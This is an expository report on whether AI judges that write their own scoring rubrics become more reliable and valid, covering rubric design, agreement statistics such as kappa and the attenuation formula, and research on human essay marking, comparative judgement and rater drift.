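# Self-Written Rubrics in AI Judges: Do They Improve Reliability and Validity?

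## What a self-written rubric is and how a judge is tested

An AI judge is a language model that scores a piece of text, or picks the better of two, in place of a human marker. Developers use AI judges to compare chatbots, grade exam answers and supply the reward for training new models, mostly because paying people to read everything is slow and expensive. In direct judging, the simplest method, the model reads the request and the response and gives a verdict, with or without free-form reasoning first. Many judges now write their own rubric, a list of criteria for the case at hand, and then score against it. Researchers compare judging with these self-written rubrics to direct judging, and also to judging with a human-written rubric for the same case.

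### One request, step by step

In one case from *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a user wants a polite email reply explaining that they have no partners yet and will follow up later. One response does this in a single 244-character paragraph. The other is 482 characters long and adds language practice sessions, which the user never mentioned. The paper also prints the instructions given to a judge that writes its own rubric.

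Their procedure takes two calls to the same model. In the first call the judge sees only the request. It works out what kind of task this is and which constraints the user stated, sketches what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to fail, and then writes four to seven criteria, each a single question that a reader could check independently. The instructions forbid rewarding length or polish unless the request calls for them. For the email, a judge might write:

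- Is the text ready to send as an email reply?
- Does it explain that the user has no partners yet?
- Does it promise to follow up later?
- Is the tone polite?
- Does it stay clear of topics the user did not raise?

In the second call, the judge receives this list and both responses. It passes or fails each response on every criterion, names the better response on each criterion, and then picks an overall winner, with no ties allowed. On the list above, the short reply passes all five checks and the long one fails the last, so the short reply wins. People also preferred the short reply. But the winner depends on the list. The human-written rubric for this case rewarded completeness of information, and the judge that used it chose the long reply.

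A model may write a different rubric each time it writes one for the same case. Each version is a rubric draw, and differences between draws add a source of variation that direct judging does not have.

The same study gave its direct judge the request and both responses, and told it to weigh as many factors as possible, reason thoroughly and then answer A or B. The study therefore compares reasoning with a list to reasoning without one. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead had its direct judge give a verdict with no explicit reasoning. A gain over this baseline could come partly from the extra reasoning rather than from the list itself.

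### Design choices

The email rubric is a prompt-only rubric, meaning the judge wrote it from the request before seeing any response. Zhang and colleagues required the people who wrote rubrics for their benchmark of 1,147 response pairs to do the same, so that features of a particular response could not influence the criteria. A rubric writer can infer many criteria from the request alone, including ones the user doesn't state. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes, and an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents needs to avoid jargon.

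A response-aware rubric is one whose writer has already read the responses. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the writer the task and a set of responses, with instructions to write criteria that have clear pass/fail boundaries and do not repeat a response or answer the question outright. This writer can see where the responses differ, whereas a prompt-only rubric may contain only criteria that both responses satisfy. However, a judge that already leans towards one response may write criteria that favour it, which is a form of criterion contamination.

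Some rubric writers also work from a reference answer. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test built on Brazilian university entrance exams, has the model Sabiá-4 break the official expected answer into yes/no items. These items rely on human knowledge of what is correct, so good results with them do not show how well a model sets criteria unaided. Sabiá-4 also graded the answers and was one of the 21 models under test, an overlap the paper lists as a threat to validity.

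Judges also differ in whether they assess one response or compare two. A judge assessing one response usually gives a number, which a researcher can compare with a human score. A judge comparing two chooses between them, and is usually measured by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it picks the response that people preferred. Guessing gives 50%. A judge that is too lenient does worse on the single-response test but may do no worse on pairs, as long as it is equally lenient to both responses. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested both formats and let the judge answer "n/a", as well as yes or no, when a criterion did not apply to a response.

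Then somebody has to turn the answers into a score. The simplest way is to count. In *BLUEX v2* every criterion carries an equal share, so a response that meets two of three gets 6.67 out of 10. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, weighed the criteria instead, giving 1.0 to an essential item, 0.9 to avoiding a pitfall, 0.7 to an important item and 0.3 to an optional one:

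score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

Suppose the two content questions in the email rubric are essential, polite tone is important, readiness to send is optional and stray topics are a pitfall. The weights add to 3.9. The long reply, which fails only on stray topics, scores 3.0 ÷ 3.9, or 0.77. A reply that fails only on readiness to send scores 3.6 ÷ 3.9, or 0.92. A plain count gives both replies four out of five.

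Analytic scoring marks each criterion separately and then combines the results, while holistic scoring gives one overall mark. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit, scores analytically. The judge handles each criterion in a separate call, which lowers the risk of a halo effect, where an overall impression influences the marks for separate criteria. The toolkit supports yes/no items, graded scales and unordered categories, and allows negative weights that subtract points. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a hybrid, in which the judge sees the whole weighted list and returns one mark from 1 to 10, but nothing forces that mark to follow the list. Similarly, in the email procedure, the judge gives item-by-item verdicts and then names an overall winner, with no formula connecting the two.

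A rubric can also cover a whole task. In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), models wrote one set of criteria for a task such as summarising news articles, usually five to eight, each with a name, a definition and a scale. Applying the same list to every response makes scores comparable across cases, but the list leaves out criteria that matter only in particular cases, such as rest breaks on a walking tour. Gunjal and colleagues compared a fixed generic list with rubrics of 7 to 20 items written for each case. Models trained on scores from the fixed list performed worse, but this is only indirect evidence about the scores.

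Rubrics came to AI from education, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). Until about 2023, developers mostly relied on overall judgements. Then systems such as G-Eval began to give the judge model fixed dimensions to score, and CheckEval broke qualities such as fluency into hand-made yes/no items, with the share of yes answers as the score. In 2024, TICK had a language model write a separate checklist for each user instruction. By 2025, developers were also using rubrics in training. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt, had a judge score them against the rubric for that prompt, and used the scores as the reward. A flaw in a rubric could now affect the model being trained as well as distort model rankings.

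### Reliability, validity and agreement

Reliability is how consistent scores stay when something incidental changes, such as the run, the judge model, the wording of the instructions or the particular rubric generated. Validity is how well scores reflect the quality the tester wants to measure. Each kind of reliability needs its own test. Zhu (2026) points out in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that repeating one prompt many times measures only the randomness in the model's output. A tester has to vary the wording to learn whether verdicts depend on it.

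Researchers use a handful of statistics for all this. Percent agreement is the share of cases on which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to read and easy to inflate, since two judges who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa corrects for that by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judges achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

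A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance.

Suppose two judges mark the same 100 responses. Both pass 60, both fail 20, and each passes 10 that the other fails, so each passes 70 and they agree on 80. If each had passed 70% at random, they would both have passed a given response with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both failed it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Rao and Callison-Burch found similar figures when two models checked the same criteria for research reports, with 78.5% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.53.

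Kappa depends on the definition of chance agreement. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, lists several definitions, including one that sets chance agreement at 0.50, the rate at which two fair coin tosses would match. The same 80 agreements then give a kappa of 0.60. The pass rate matters even more. If each judge passes 90 of 100 responses, chance agreement under Cohen's definition is 0.82, so two judges who agree on 82 responses have a kappa of zero. For graded scales there is a weighted version, usually quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

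Krippendorff's alpha has the same aim but is calculated from disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can be used with any number of judges, missing scores and different kinds of scale. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses, rather than from differences between judges or noise. One version applies to a single judge's scores and another to the average of several judges' scores. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures whether two sets of scores put the responses in the same order, so a judge who scores every response one point too low still gets a perfect rank correlation.

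One of these statistics can be low while another is high on the same data. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared a judge with reference labels on four graded criteria for chatbot conversations, the two matched exactly on only 38% to 58% of items, but the rank correlations were between 0.70 and 0.79. The judge was usually within one step of the label. Whether that is good enough depends on whether one needs exact scores or only a ranking.

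The same statistic can also be evidence about either reliability or validity, so an "agreement of 0.6" means little unless we know whose judgments were compared. Kappa between two AI judges is evidence about reliability (here, inter-judge agreement), while kappa between an AI judge and careful human labels is evidence about validity.

### What reliability limits

Classical test theory, the older statistics of exams and questionnaires, treats every score as a true score plus an error. Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores, so it depends on how much the responses differ as well as on the judge. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists, with the correct verdict on every item settled in advance. The judge erred on 4.72% of items. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.5223 for the judge's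 verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at that level, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how widely the answers varied in quality. We can therefore learn very little about a judge from a reliability of 0.52 without knowing the spread of the responses.

Reliability does set a limit on validity. The attenuation formula, which *A standard for test reliability in group research* traces to the psychologist Charles Spearman, is:

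observed correlation = correlation of the true scores × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

A score's correlation with any outside standard cannot exceed the square root of the score's own reliability, because neither the correlation between the true scores nor the standard's reliability can exceed 1. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a measure with a reliability of 0.40, whose correlation with even a perfectly reliable standard cannot exceed about 0.63.

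Human scores also contain errors, and the formula applies to them equally. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, simulated pairs of human markers with known amounts of error. At one fairly high noise level, the two markers reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.68 with each other, while a perfect predictor of the true score reached 0.89 against their average. An AI judge can therefore match the human average better than one human matches another without having any insight that people lack. Very noisy labels can also make a good judge look poor. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of AI judges on occupational tasks, estimates the reliability of its human averages per occupation at 0.093, which would cap the correlation of even an error-free judge near 0.30. The audit rightly treats that number as context that depends on assumptions.

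The assumptions are that errors average out to zero, that they are unrelated to the true score, and that the errors in different scores are unrelated to each other. The last is probably the biggest concern with AI judges, because two models that both overrate polished prose make the same mistakes, and shared mistakes get counted as part of the true score.

Estimated reliability is then too high. If the judge shares a bias with the human labelers, its correlation with their labels can exceed the supposed ceiling.

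When a judge chooses between two responses, a simpler limit holds that requires no assumptions about its errors. If two runs of the judge disagree on a pair, one of them is wrong. Two runs that agree on 80 of 100 pairs therefore make at least 20 errors in 200 judgments, so their average pairwise accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

High reliability does not guarantee validity. Two judges who always choose the longer response will agree on all of 100 pairs, giving a kappa of 1. If people preferred the longer response in only 40 of those pairs, both judges are right 40% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The example is realistic. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs for their benchmark partly because the worse response was at least one and a half times as long, or better formatted, or more confident in tone. Classical theory does not count a consistent preference for length as error, because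 its "true score" is the average that the scoring procedure would give in the long run, and that average includes the preference. A rubric can even strengthen the preference if both judges write down "covers the topic in depth" and tick it for whichever response is longer.

### Three separate claims

The claim that self-written rubrics improve AI judges may mean that the scores become more repeatable, more accurate, or better explained, and each of these needs different evidence.

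To test repeatability, an experimenter repeats the whole procedure, including writing the rubric, and compares the spread of scores with the spread when the same model judges the same responses directly. Reusing one rubric in every run leaves out the variation between rubrics, so the scores will look steadier than they would in use.

Testing whether a self-written rubric makes a judge more accurate requires comparing the same model's judgments of the same cases, with and without the rubric, against an outside standard such as human preferences or answers known to be correct. Agreement among AI judges, however high, cannot replace that standard.

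Explanations can be useful even when the scores are no better. In Zhu's data, 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so whoever maintains those checklists knows which lines to rewrite. But a completed checklist explains a score only if the judge based the score on it, and Rao and Callison-Burch caution that a model's stated reasons are rationalisations after the fact. Researchers can test this by changing or removing a criterion and checking whether the score changes.

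## Experiments on analytic and holistic marking by people

Schools and exam boards adopted rubrics because markers gave the same work very different marks. In 1912 the American researchers Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott had 142 English teachers mark the same two papers out of 100. *Analytic or Holistic* (Jönsson and Balan, 2018) reports that the marks ranged from 60 to 97 on one paper and from 50 to 97 on the other. Marks for a history paper varied even more, and Starch and Elliott blamed the examiners and the grading process rather than the subject.

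Teachers were not much more consistent with themselves than with each other. In 1930 Walter Eells had 61 teachers mark history and geography answers twice, 11 weeks apart. On most answers only about a quarter of them gave the same mark both times, and reliability was between 0.25 and 0.51. The attenuation formula implies that marks this unreliable can have a correlation of at most about 0.50 to 0.71 with any outside measure of what the students knew.

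These teachers had no shared criteria, and later critics thought the exam questions poor. But almost a century later, Hunter Brimi repeated Starch and Elliott's English study with teachers trained specifically in assessing writing, and their marks still ranged from 50 to 93.

In 1961, Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton of the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, studied why readers disagree about the merit of essays. They gave 300 essays by first-year college students to 53 readers, including English teachers, scientists, lawyers, editors and business executives, and asked each reader to sort the essays into nine piles by merit, without giving them any criteria. Every essay ended up in at least five different piles, and 94% ended up in seven or more. The typical correlation between two readers was only 0.31.

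Only some of this disagreement was noise. When the researchers grouped readers who had ranked the essays similarly, they found one group that cared mostly about ideas and others that cared about errors, organisation, wording or personal flavour. Two readers could therefore disagree while each applied a sensible standard consistently. The experiment was designed to bring out such differences, so we can learn little from it about how much readers would disagree after being told what to look for.

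### Trained readers and anchor essays

Two remedies for inconsistent marking were to split the mark into criteria, or to keep a single overall mark (holistic scoring) and train readers to use the scale in the same way. Fred Godshalk, Frances Swineford and William Coffman supported holistic scoring in a 1966 study for the College Board, which runs American college entrance tests. Students wrote on five topics, and five readers scored each essay quickly on a three-point scale after practising on sample essays. The total of each student's 25 readings had a reliability of about 0.84. This result helped holistic scoring gain acceptance in large exams, although no exam board could afford 25 readings for every candidate.

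The method that spread from there relies heavily on anchor essays, which are samples the organisers have already scored to show what each score looks like. *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores* (Singer and LeMahieu, 2011) describes a typical session, run by the National Writing Project, an American network of writing teachers. Readers discussed the scoring guide and the anchors, then scored practice papers for about six hours until they reached a set level of agreement. They had to requalify after every long break, including meals. Two readers scored each paper, and a third settled any difference of more than one point.

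Holistic scores agreed 94% to 96% of the time under this regime. However, the organisers counted two scores as agreeing if they were within one point of each other on a six-point scale, which is easy when most papers score near the middle.

Holistic markers in modern exams still use a rubric, with a written description of each level and examples for comparison. Most experiments on human markers compare this kind of scoring with analytic scoring. A direct AI judge usually has neither descriptions nor examples, so the human results are better evidence on whether splitting up a judgement helps than on whether written criteria help.

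### Splitting up the judgement

Jönsson and Balan ran a small randomised experiment on the first of these questions. They gave 24 Swedish teachers four pieces of writing by each of four 12-year-olds learning English. Thirteen teachers received the pieces one assignment at a time over a semester, graded each piece, then gave each pupil a final grade. The other eleven received all the pieces at once and gave only the final grades.

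| | Analytic group | Holistic group |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade | 66% | 46% |
| Same or neighbouring grade | 94% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Rank correlation | 0.97 | 0.94 |

A gain of 20 percentage points is large, but "analytic" has an unusual meaning here. The teachers split the work by assignment, not by criterion, so nobody scored grammar or content separately. Unlike the holistic group, they had also graded every text before the final session, and familiarity alone may have helped.

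The sample is also small, with grades for only four pupils. Jönsson and Balan tested the difference on pairs of teachers, and each teacher belongs to many pairs, so the very small p-value they report overstates the certainty. They also count 91 pairs in the analytic group, which is the number for 14 teachers, but the group's 13 teachers form only 78.

The written justifications are perhaps more informative than the grades. The teachers made 537 references to qualities of the writing, about 40% of them to style. The two groups mentioned much the same qualities, though the holistic group said more about organisation. Nearly all the teachers also put the four pupils in the same order, as the high rank correlations show. They disagreed about where a B ends and a C begins, or about how much each quality should count. A list of criteria settles these questions only if it also defines levels and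 weights. Jönsson and Balan add that teachers who know somebody will read their reasons probably mention only the respectable ones.

A much larger German comparison did split the judgement by criterion. *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education* (Schipolowski and Böhme, 2016) used short texts that 1,365 eighth-graders wrote for seven tasks, such as a newspaper report or a letter to the editor. One group of seven raters answered 14 yes/no questions about each text, on points such as punctuation, text structure and the main arguments. A second, holistic group of seven gave each text an overall mark on a five-level scale and then, in separate rounds, marks for content, style and language. Every rater had about 80 hours of training, and the holistic group had sample texts for each level. For each task, two raters from the same group scored roughly 200 of the texts.

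The middle column below gives the median agreement on a single yes/no criterion, and the last column gives the median reliability when the researchers added the criteria up.

| | Holistic mark | Single criterion | Sum of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Content | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Style or structure | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Language | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Reliability was poor on single criteria. Raters agreed on them 83% of the time, but they would have reached most of that agreement by chance, and on a few criteria, including grammar and vocabulary, kappa fell to about 0.30 or lower for several tasks. Raters were also less consistent with their own earlier answers on the criteria (0.71) than on the holistic scales (0.84). Breaking a judgement into small questions does not seem to make the questions easy. Answering "Is the vocabulary adequate?" requires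 a judgement of quality, just as an overall mark does, and the rater has to choose a single cutoff between yes and no.

The sum of all 14 criteria was about as reliable as one holistic mark. For content, raters agreed clearly better when they judged it as a whole than when they ticked off its parts. Schipolowski and Böhme also concluded that the two methods measured the same ability. This is some evidence of validity, but it comes from comparing the methods with each other rather than with an outside measure of writing.

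Stephen Klein and colleagues found something similar in 1998 with hands-on science tasks for schoolchildren. Readers agreed more on single questions when they scored analytically, but this advantage largely disappeared when the researchers averaged scores over all the questions in a task, and analytic scoring took longer. Analytic scoring probably did better there than on German essays because science questions have parts that are right or wrong.

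### What adding up does

In the German study, 14 criteria that were not very reliable individually produced a fairly reliable total. Most of that improvement doesn't require better judgement. If a rater is a little too generous on one criterion and a little too harsh on another, the errors partly cancel in the sum, while real differences between texts add up.

How much this helps depends on how far the criteria overlap. Suppose there are *k* criteria with equal spread, each with reliability *r*. The true scores on any two of them have a correlation of *c*, and a rater's errors on different criteria are unrelated. Then:

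reliability of the sum = r(1 + (k − 1)c) ÷ [r(1 + (k − 1)c) + 1 − r]

If 14 criteria each have a reliability of 0.46 and all measure the same thing (*c* = 1), their sum has a reliability of 0.92. If their true scores correlate at 0.5, the sum's reliability is 0.86. If their true scores are uncorrelated, it is 0.46, the same as for a single criterion.

The German total reached only 0.73, perhaps partly because some of the criteria overlapped little. One rater also answered all 14 questions about a text before moving to the next, so a strict rater, or one influenced by a halo effect, would make the same error on many criteria, and those errors would not cancel out in the total.

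Holistic scoring can get the same benefit from more readers. By the same formula, the average of two independent holistic marks, each with a reliability of 0.69, would have a reliability of about 0.82, better than one rater's 14-item total. The average of four would reach 0.90. A test of whether criteria improve judgement should therefore compare the summed checklist with an average of several overall marks, because comparing it with only one mixes up the effect of the criteria with the effect of averaging. The same applies to AI judges, which can easily produce several overall scores.

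Because overlapping criteria give a steadier total, averaging also tempts anyone who wants high reliability to keep the criteria that go together and drop the rest. Schipolowski and Böhme excluded vocabulary from their later analyses because raters could not agree on it. This was statistically reasonable, and the 0.73 still includes vocabulary, but a writing score without it measures a narrower set of skills. An exam board also narrows what it measures when it replaces "the argument is convincing" with "the essay gives three reasons". Markers will agree more, but they will also give high marks to students whose three reasons are bad.

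Adding up scores on separate criteria also gives each criterion a weight, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Five of the 14 German criteria concerned language, so correct language was worth more than a third of the points. The holistic raters seem to have valued it less. In the four tasks that Schipolowski and Böhme analysed in detail, the overall impression correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with content and at only 0.65 to 0.76 with language, after correction for measurement error.

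Another objection to summing scores is that strength on one criterion makes up for failure on another. A fluent essay on the wrong question can collect most of the points. To prevent this, the German scheme automatically failed a text on the other content criteria if it showed no grasp of the task. A plain count or weighted average has no such rule unless its designer anticipates the problem and adds one.

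### What goes into an overall mark

Defenders of holistic marking argue that an experienced marker can handle such cases without a rule, by weighing all the qualities together. Markers do not report their weights, so it is hard to know whether they do this well. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) describes an attempt to estimate these weights at a British university. Markers in one science department gave 3,436 exam essays an overall percentage as usual, and also recorded a level, from fail to excellent, on each of seven criteria. The researchers trained a random forest, a prediction method that combines many decision trees, to predict the overall mark from the seven levels, and measured how much each criterion contributed to the prediction.

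Beforehand, a small team of staff had written down the weights they expected. In their view, critical thinking should count for 50% of the mark in the second year and 60% in the third. In the model, it contributed 32% and 31%. Knowledge and understanding contributed just over half in both years, compared with the expected 45% and 35%. Sentence structure and scientific language, which the team had weighted at zero, together contributed 9%.

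If those figures are right, the markers rewarded knowledge more than their department believed, and did not shift towards critical thinking as students advanced. But a criterion's contribution to the prediction does not exactly measure the weight markers gave it. Several of the criteria correlated above 0.7, and when two criteria rise and fall together a model can predict the mark from either, so the split between them is partly arbitrary. The same marker also gave both the overall mark and the level on each criterion, and may have chosen levels to suit a mark already in mind.

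The department later moved to fully analytic marking, and markers trusted the new formula because it drew on weights estimated from their own marks. This makes the new marks continuous with the old ones, but it also builds in the preference for knowledge over critical thinking that the exercise had revealed.

Asking for both kinds of score is also a problem because one may affect the other. Singer and LeMahieu had readers score 257 papers by middle-school students in four ways: an overall mark followed by scores for six traits, the trait scores followed by the overall mark, the overall mark alone, or the trait scores alone. The overall mark averaged 2.77 when given first, 2.79 when given alone, and 3.00 when given after the trait scores. Agreement between readers was about the same whichever came first, so a reliability check would not have revealed the change.

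Singer and LeMahieu think that readers going trait by trait look for evidence of success and give the benefit of the doubt each time, so that generosity builds up. Their interviews fit this explanation better than the scores do. Readers who scored only the traits should also have been generous, but they gave ideas an average of 2.88, almost the same as the 2.89 from readers who started with the overall mark. The traits-first group gave 3.22, but it had only six readers, who may simply have been lenient even though the researchers picked them at random. The safer conclusion is that an overall mark given after a list of criteria is not an independent check on the list. One reader described adding it as "like icing on the cake", and in one recorded session a reader spent two pages of transcript on the traits and one sentence on the overall mark.

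### The reviews, and a rubric without training

Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics in 2007. They concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when they are analytic, specific to the topic, and come with examples or rater training. However, most of the assessments they reviewed still fell below the usual threshold for acceptable reliability. Jonsson and Svingby did not find that a rubric makes scores valid by itself.

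The preference for topic-specific rubrics makes sense because they leave markers less to interpret. A general rubric might require "relevant evidence", and each marker must then decide what counts as relevant, while a task-specific rubric can specify the evidence. However, teachers cannot show a task-specific rubric to students in advance without giving away the answers, and somebody has to write a new one for every task. An AI judge that writes its own rubric for each case removes most of that labour, but it does not supply the examples or training that accompanied the better results.

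Later reviews did not settle whether analytic or holistic marking is better. In a 2010 review of work in higher education, Y. Malini Reddy and Heidi Andrade found that many studies did not check the reliability or validity of their rubrics, and that the validity research mostly concerned the rubrics' language. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* cites Susan Brookhart's 2018 review, also of higher education, for the conclusion that neither type of rubric is better for reliability, validity or learning. However, the studies Brookhart collected all reported good results, so they can hardly show which type fails less often.

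In 2020, Ernesto Panadero and Anders Jonsson examined the usual criticisms of rubrics, which are that they standardise work, encourage students to tick boxes and cannot capture everything that makes work good. They found that many of these arguments rested on opinion or personal experience rather than data. This weakens the case against rubrics but does little to show that they improve accuracy.

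In 2010, Ali Reza Rezaei and Michael Lovorn tested whether a rubric improves marking. They wrote two answers to the same social science question, one polished but incomplete and the other complete but full of mistakes in spelling, grammar and sentence structure. Each participant marked one of the answers twice, with and without a rubric. Participants gave too much credit for clean prose and too little for content, even when they used the rubric. Rezaei and Lovorn concluded that a rubric may improve neither reliability nor validity if raters are not well trained in using it.

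This design comes closer than the others to the question about AI judges, because it compares a rubric with no rubric and the researchers knew which answer had the better content. But participants who had already marked an answer may have stuck to their first impression, and two invented answers are a narrow basis for a general claim. Still, it shows that even when a rubric has a criterion for content, markers can mark the content down because the page is messy.

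Training does not guarantee reliable marking either. Schipolowski and Böhme note that earlier studies often found only a small effect of training on reliability, and their own raters could not agree on vocabulary after 80 hours of training.

### Comparing scripts without a rubric

Comparative judgement drops the criteria altogether. A judge sees two scripts, decides which is better, and moves on to another pair. Many judges do this, and a statistical model turns their decisions into a score for each script. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that script A beats script B depends only on the difference between their scores:

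P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Two scripts with equal scores each win half the time, and a script that is one point ahead wins about 73% of the time. Judges who differ in strictness can still agree because they don't have to decide what counts as a B, which is what the Swedish teachers disagreed about.

The results look impressive. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, about three-quarters of them from education. The median reliability was 0.91 by the standard measure, called scale separation reliability:

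SSR = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) ÷ variance of the scores

If the scores have a variance of 4 and a typical standard error of 0.6, SSR is (4 − 0.36) ÷ 4, or 0.91. This figure depends on the model's estimate of its error, and researchers have disagreed about whether it shows how well a second group of judges would reproduce the scores.

A more direct way to find out is to split the judges into two random groups, calculate scores from each group separately and correlate the two sets of scores. Kinnear and colleagues did this 100 times for each dataset and took the median. The typical result across datasets was 0.79. On SSR, 95% of the datasets passed the common threshold of 0.70, but only 67% passed it on the split-half measure. In the worst case, with nine novice judges, SSR was 0.76 and the split-half correlation was 0.26.

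Part of the gap arises only because each half has half the data. The standard correction, 2 × 0.79 ÷ (1 + 0.79), gives 0.88, which is close to 0.91. Kinnear and colleagues conclude that SSR is a usable stand-in for agreement between groups of judges if researchers require at least 0.80 rather than 0.70. They could get data for only a minority of the eligible papers, so the true results may be somewhat worse.

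A more serious problem affects adaptive comparative judgement, in which software uses earlier results to pair scripts of similar apparent quality. This is meant to save effort, but chance results early on influence later pairings and can exaggerate the differences between scripts' scores, which raises SSR. In the meta-analysis, SSR averaged 0.92 for adaptive sessions and 0.85 for non-adaptive sessions in the same range of comparisons per script. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, a sympathetic history of the method, accepts that the adaptive part of the algorithm was at fault. In one trial with English exam essays by 16-year-olds, the adaptive SSR was 0.97 before correction and 0.84 after. A non-adaptive run reached only 0.72, but its scores correlated slightly better with outside measures.

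These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.69 for a holistic mark in the German study. That was the reliability of one reader's score, while a comparative judgement score pools decisions from many judges. Pooling the scores of four readers in the German study would have raised the reliability to about 0.90. Pooling also takes more time. Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026), in *Beyond reliability*, cite a case in which five science teachers took 14 hours to judge 154 short answers by comparison and 3 hours to mark them in the ordinary way.

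Egelandsdal and Færstad also tried the adaptive method on 107 law exam papers at a Norwegian university, with nine experienced examiners. SSR was between 0.85 and 0.89. When course coordinators turned the ranking into grades, more than 90% of papers came within one grade of their original mark, but fewer than half matched it exactly. Most of the original grades were each given by a single examiner, so they are not a firm standard and may account for some of the mismatch. The course coordinators and an independent expert then reread papers on which the two methods disagreed. They found that the examiners making the comparisons had often favoured clear structure and readability over deeper legal reasoning. Because they reread only disputed papers, it is unknown how often the same preference decided the rest. A preference that the examiners shared would not have lowered SSR.

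## Drift, contamination and shifting criteria among human raters

The Norwegian law examiners, who favoured readable papers over well-reasoned ones, compared the papers without a rubric. Markers who have a rubric may still apply it more strictly at the end of the exam season than at the start, let one quality affect their scores for the others, or give credit for something irrelevant. People who write their own criteria, as many AI judges now do, may choose criteria that suit a verdict they have already reached.

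### Rater drift

Rater drift is a change over time in how strictly a marker scores, or on what basis. If a marker's average falls from 62 in the first week to 58 in the third, the marker may have become stricter, or the later scripts may have been worse. To tell which, exam boards need the marker to score work that an expert has already marked, or to score the same work again later.

*Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013) describes two checks that English exam boards ran in geography and psychology between 2009 and 2011. The boards scanned each script, split it into single answers and sent these to markers online. In the first check, the boards included answers that the chief examiner had already marked, and the markers could not tell which ones. In the second, called backreading, a team leader re-marked an answer after seeing the first mark. A leader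 who sees a 7 is probably more likely to give a 7, so backreading may overstate agreement. The hidden answers are a fairer test, but the boards used few of them and did not choose them at random.

Researchers often analyse such data with a many-facet Rasch model, which places candidates, questions and markers on a single scale. For any two neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4, the model assumes:

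log odds of the higher score = candidate's ability − question's difficulty − marker's severity − difficulty of the step from the lower score to the higher

If the ability is 1.0, the question's difficulty 0.2, the marker's severity 0.3 and the step 0, the result is 0.5, or odds of about 1.65 to 1 (a 62% chance) of the higher score. With a marker whose severity is 0.8, the chance falls to 50%. To look for drift, a researcher estimates each marker's severity for each day and checks whether it changes.

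The model works only if the markers' workloads overlap. Otherwise a strict marker with strong candidates can produce the same scores as a lenient marker with weak ones. The model also assumes that a marker is about equally strict with every candidate and on every question, which may not be true. In a study of a German test for foreign learners, Eckes found that raters were fairly consistent overall but much less consistent from one criterion to another. When Baird and colleagues fitted the model to their exams, the fit was poor for an unusually high proportion of candidates.

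In 2000, Peter Congdon and Joy McQueen used this model on a writing test for 8,285 primary-school pupils. Sixteen trained raters scored the work over seven days, with two raters for each piece, then re-scored the first day's work at the end. Ten of the sixteen were significantly stricter or more lenient on the last day than on the first. Each rater gave roughly 150 scores a day, though, so even a modest shift could reach statistical significance. The result does show that a testing programme cannot estimate a rater's severity once and correct all their scores by the same amount.

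Later studies found less drift on average. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, analysed quality checks from England's 2008 writing test for 14-year-olds. They found no significant overall trend in severity, but individual raters' severity was unstable over time. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report on checks from the same test, found that new markers started out 0.9 of a mark more severe than the expert panel on the shorter writing task, and experienced markers 0.4 of a mark more severe. By the fifth check, the new markers had become half a mark more lenient and the experienced markers a quarter of a mark more lenient.

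This drift brought both groups closer to the panel's marks, so drift does not always make marking worse. But the markers knew that someone was watching these checks and that they could lose the work if they did badly, so they may have been less careful with ordinary scripts.

Baird and colleagues found no drift within any exam season either. From one year to the next, markers' severity was moderately stable in geography, but in psychology a marker's severity in one year did not significantly predict their severity in the next. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), a study of an English exam from 2002 to 2014, found that individual raters did not keep the same severity or consistency.

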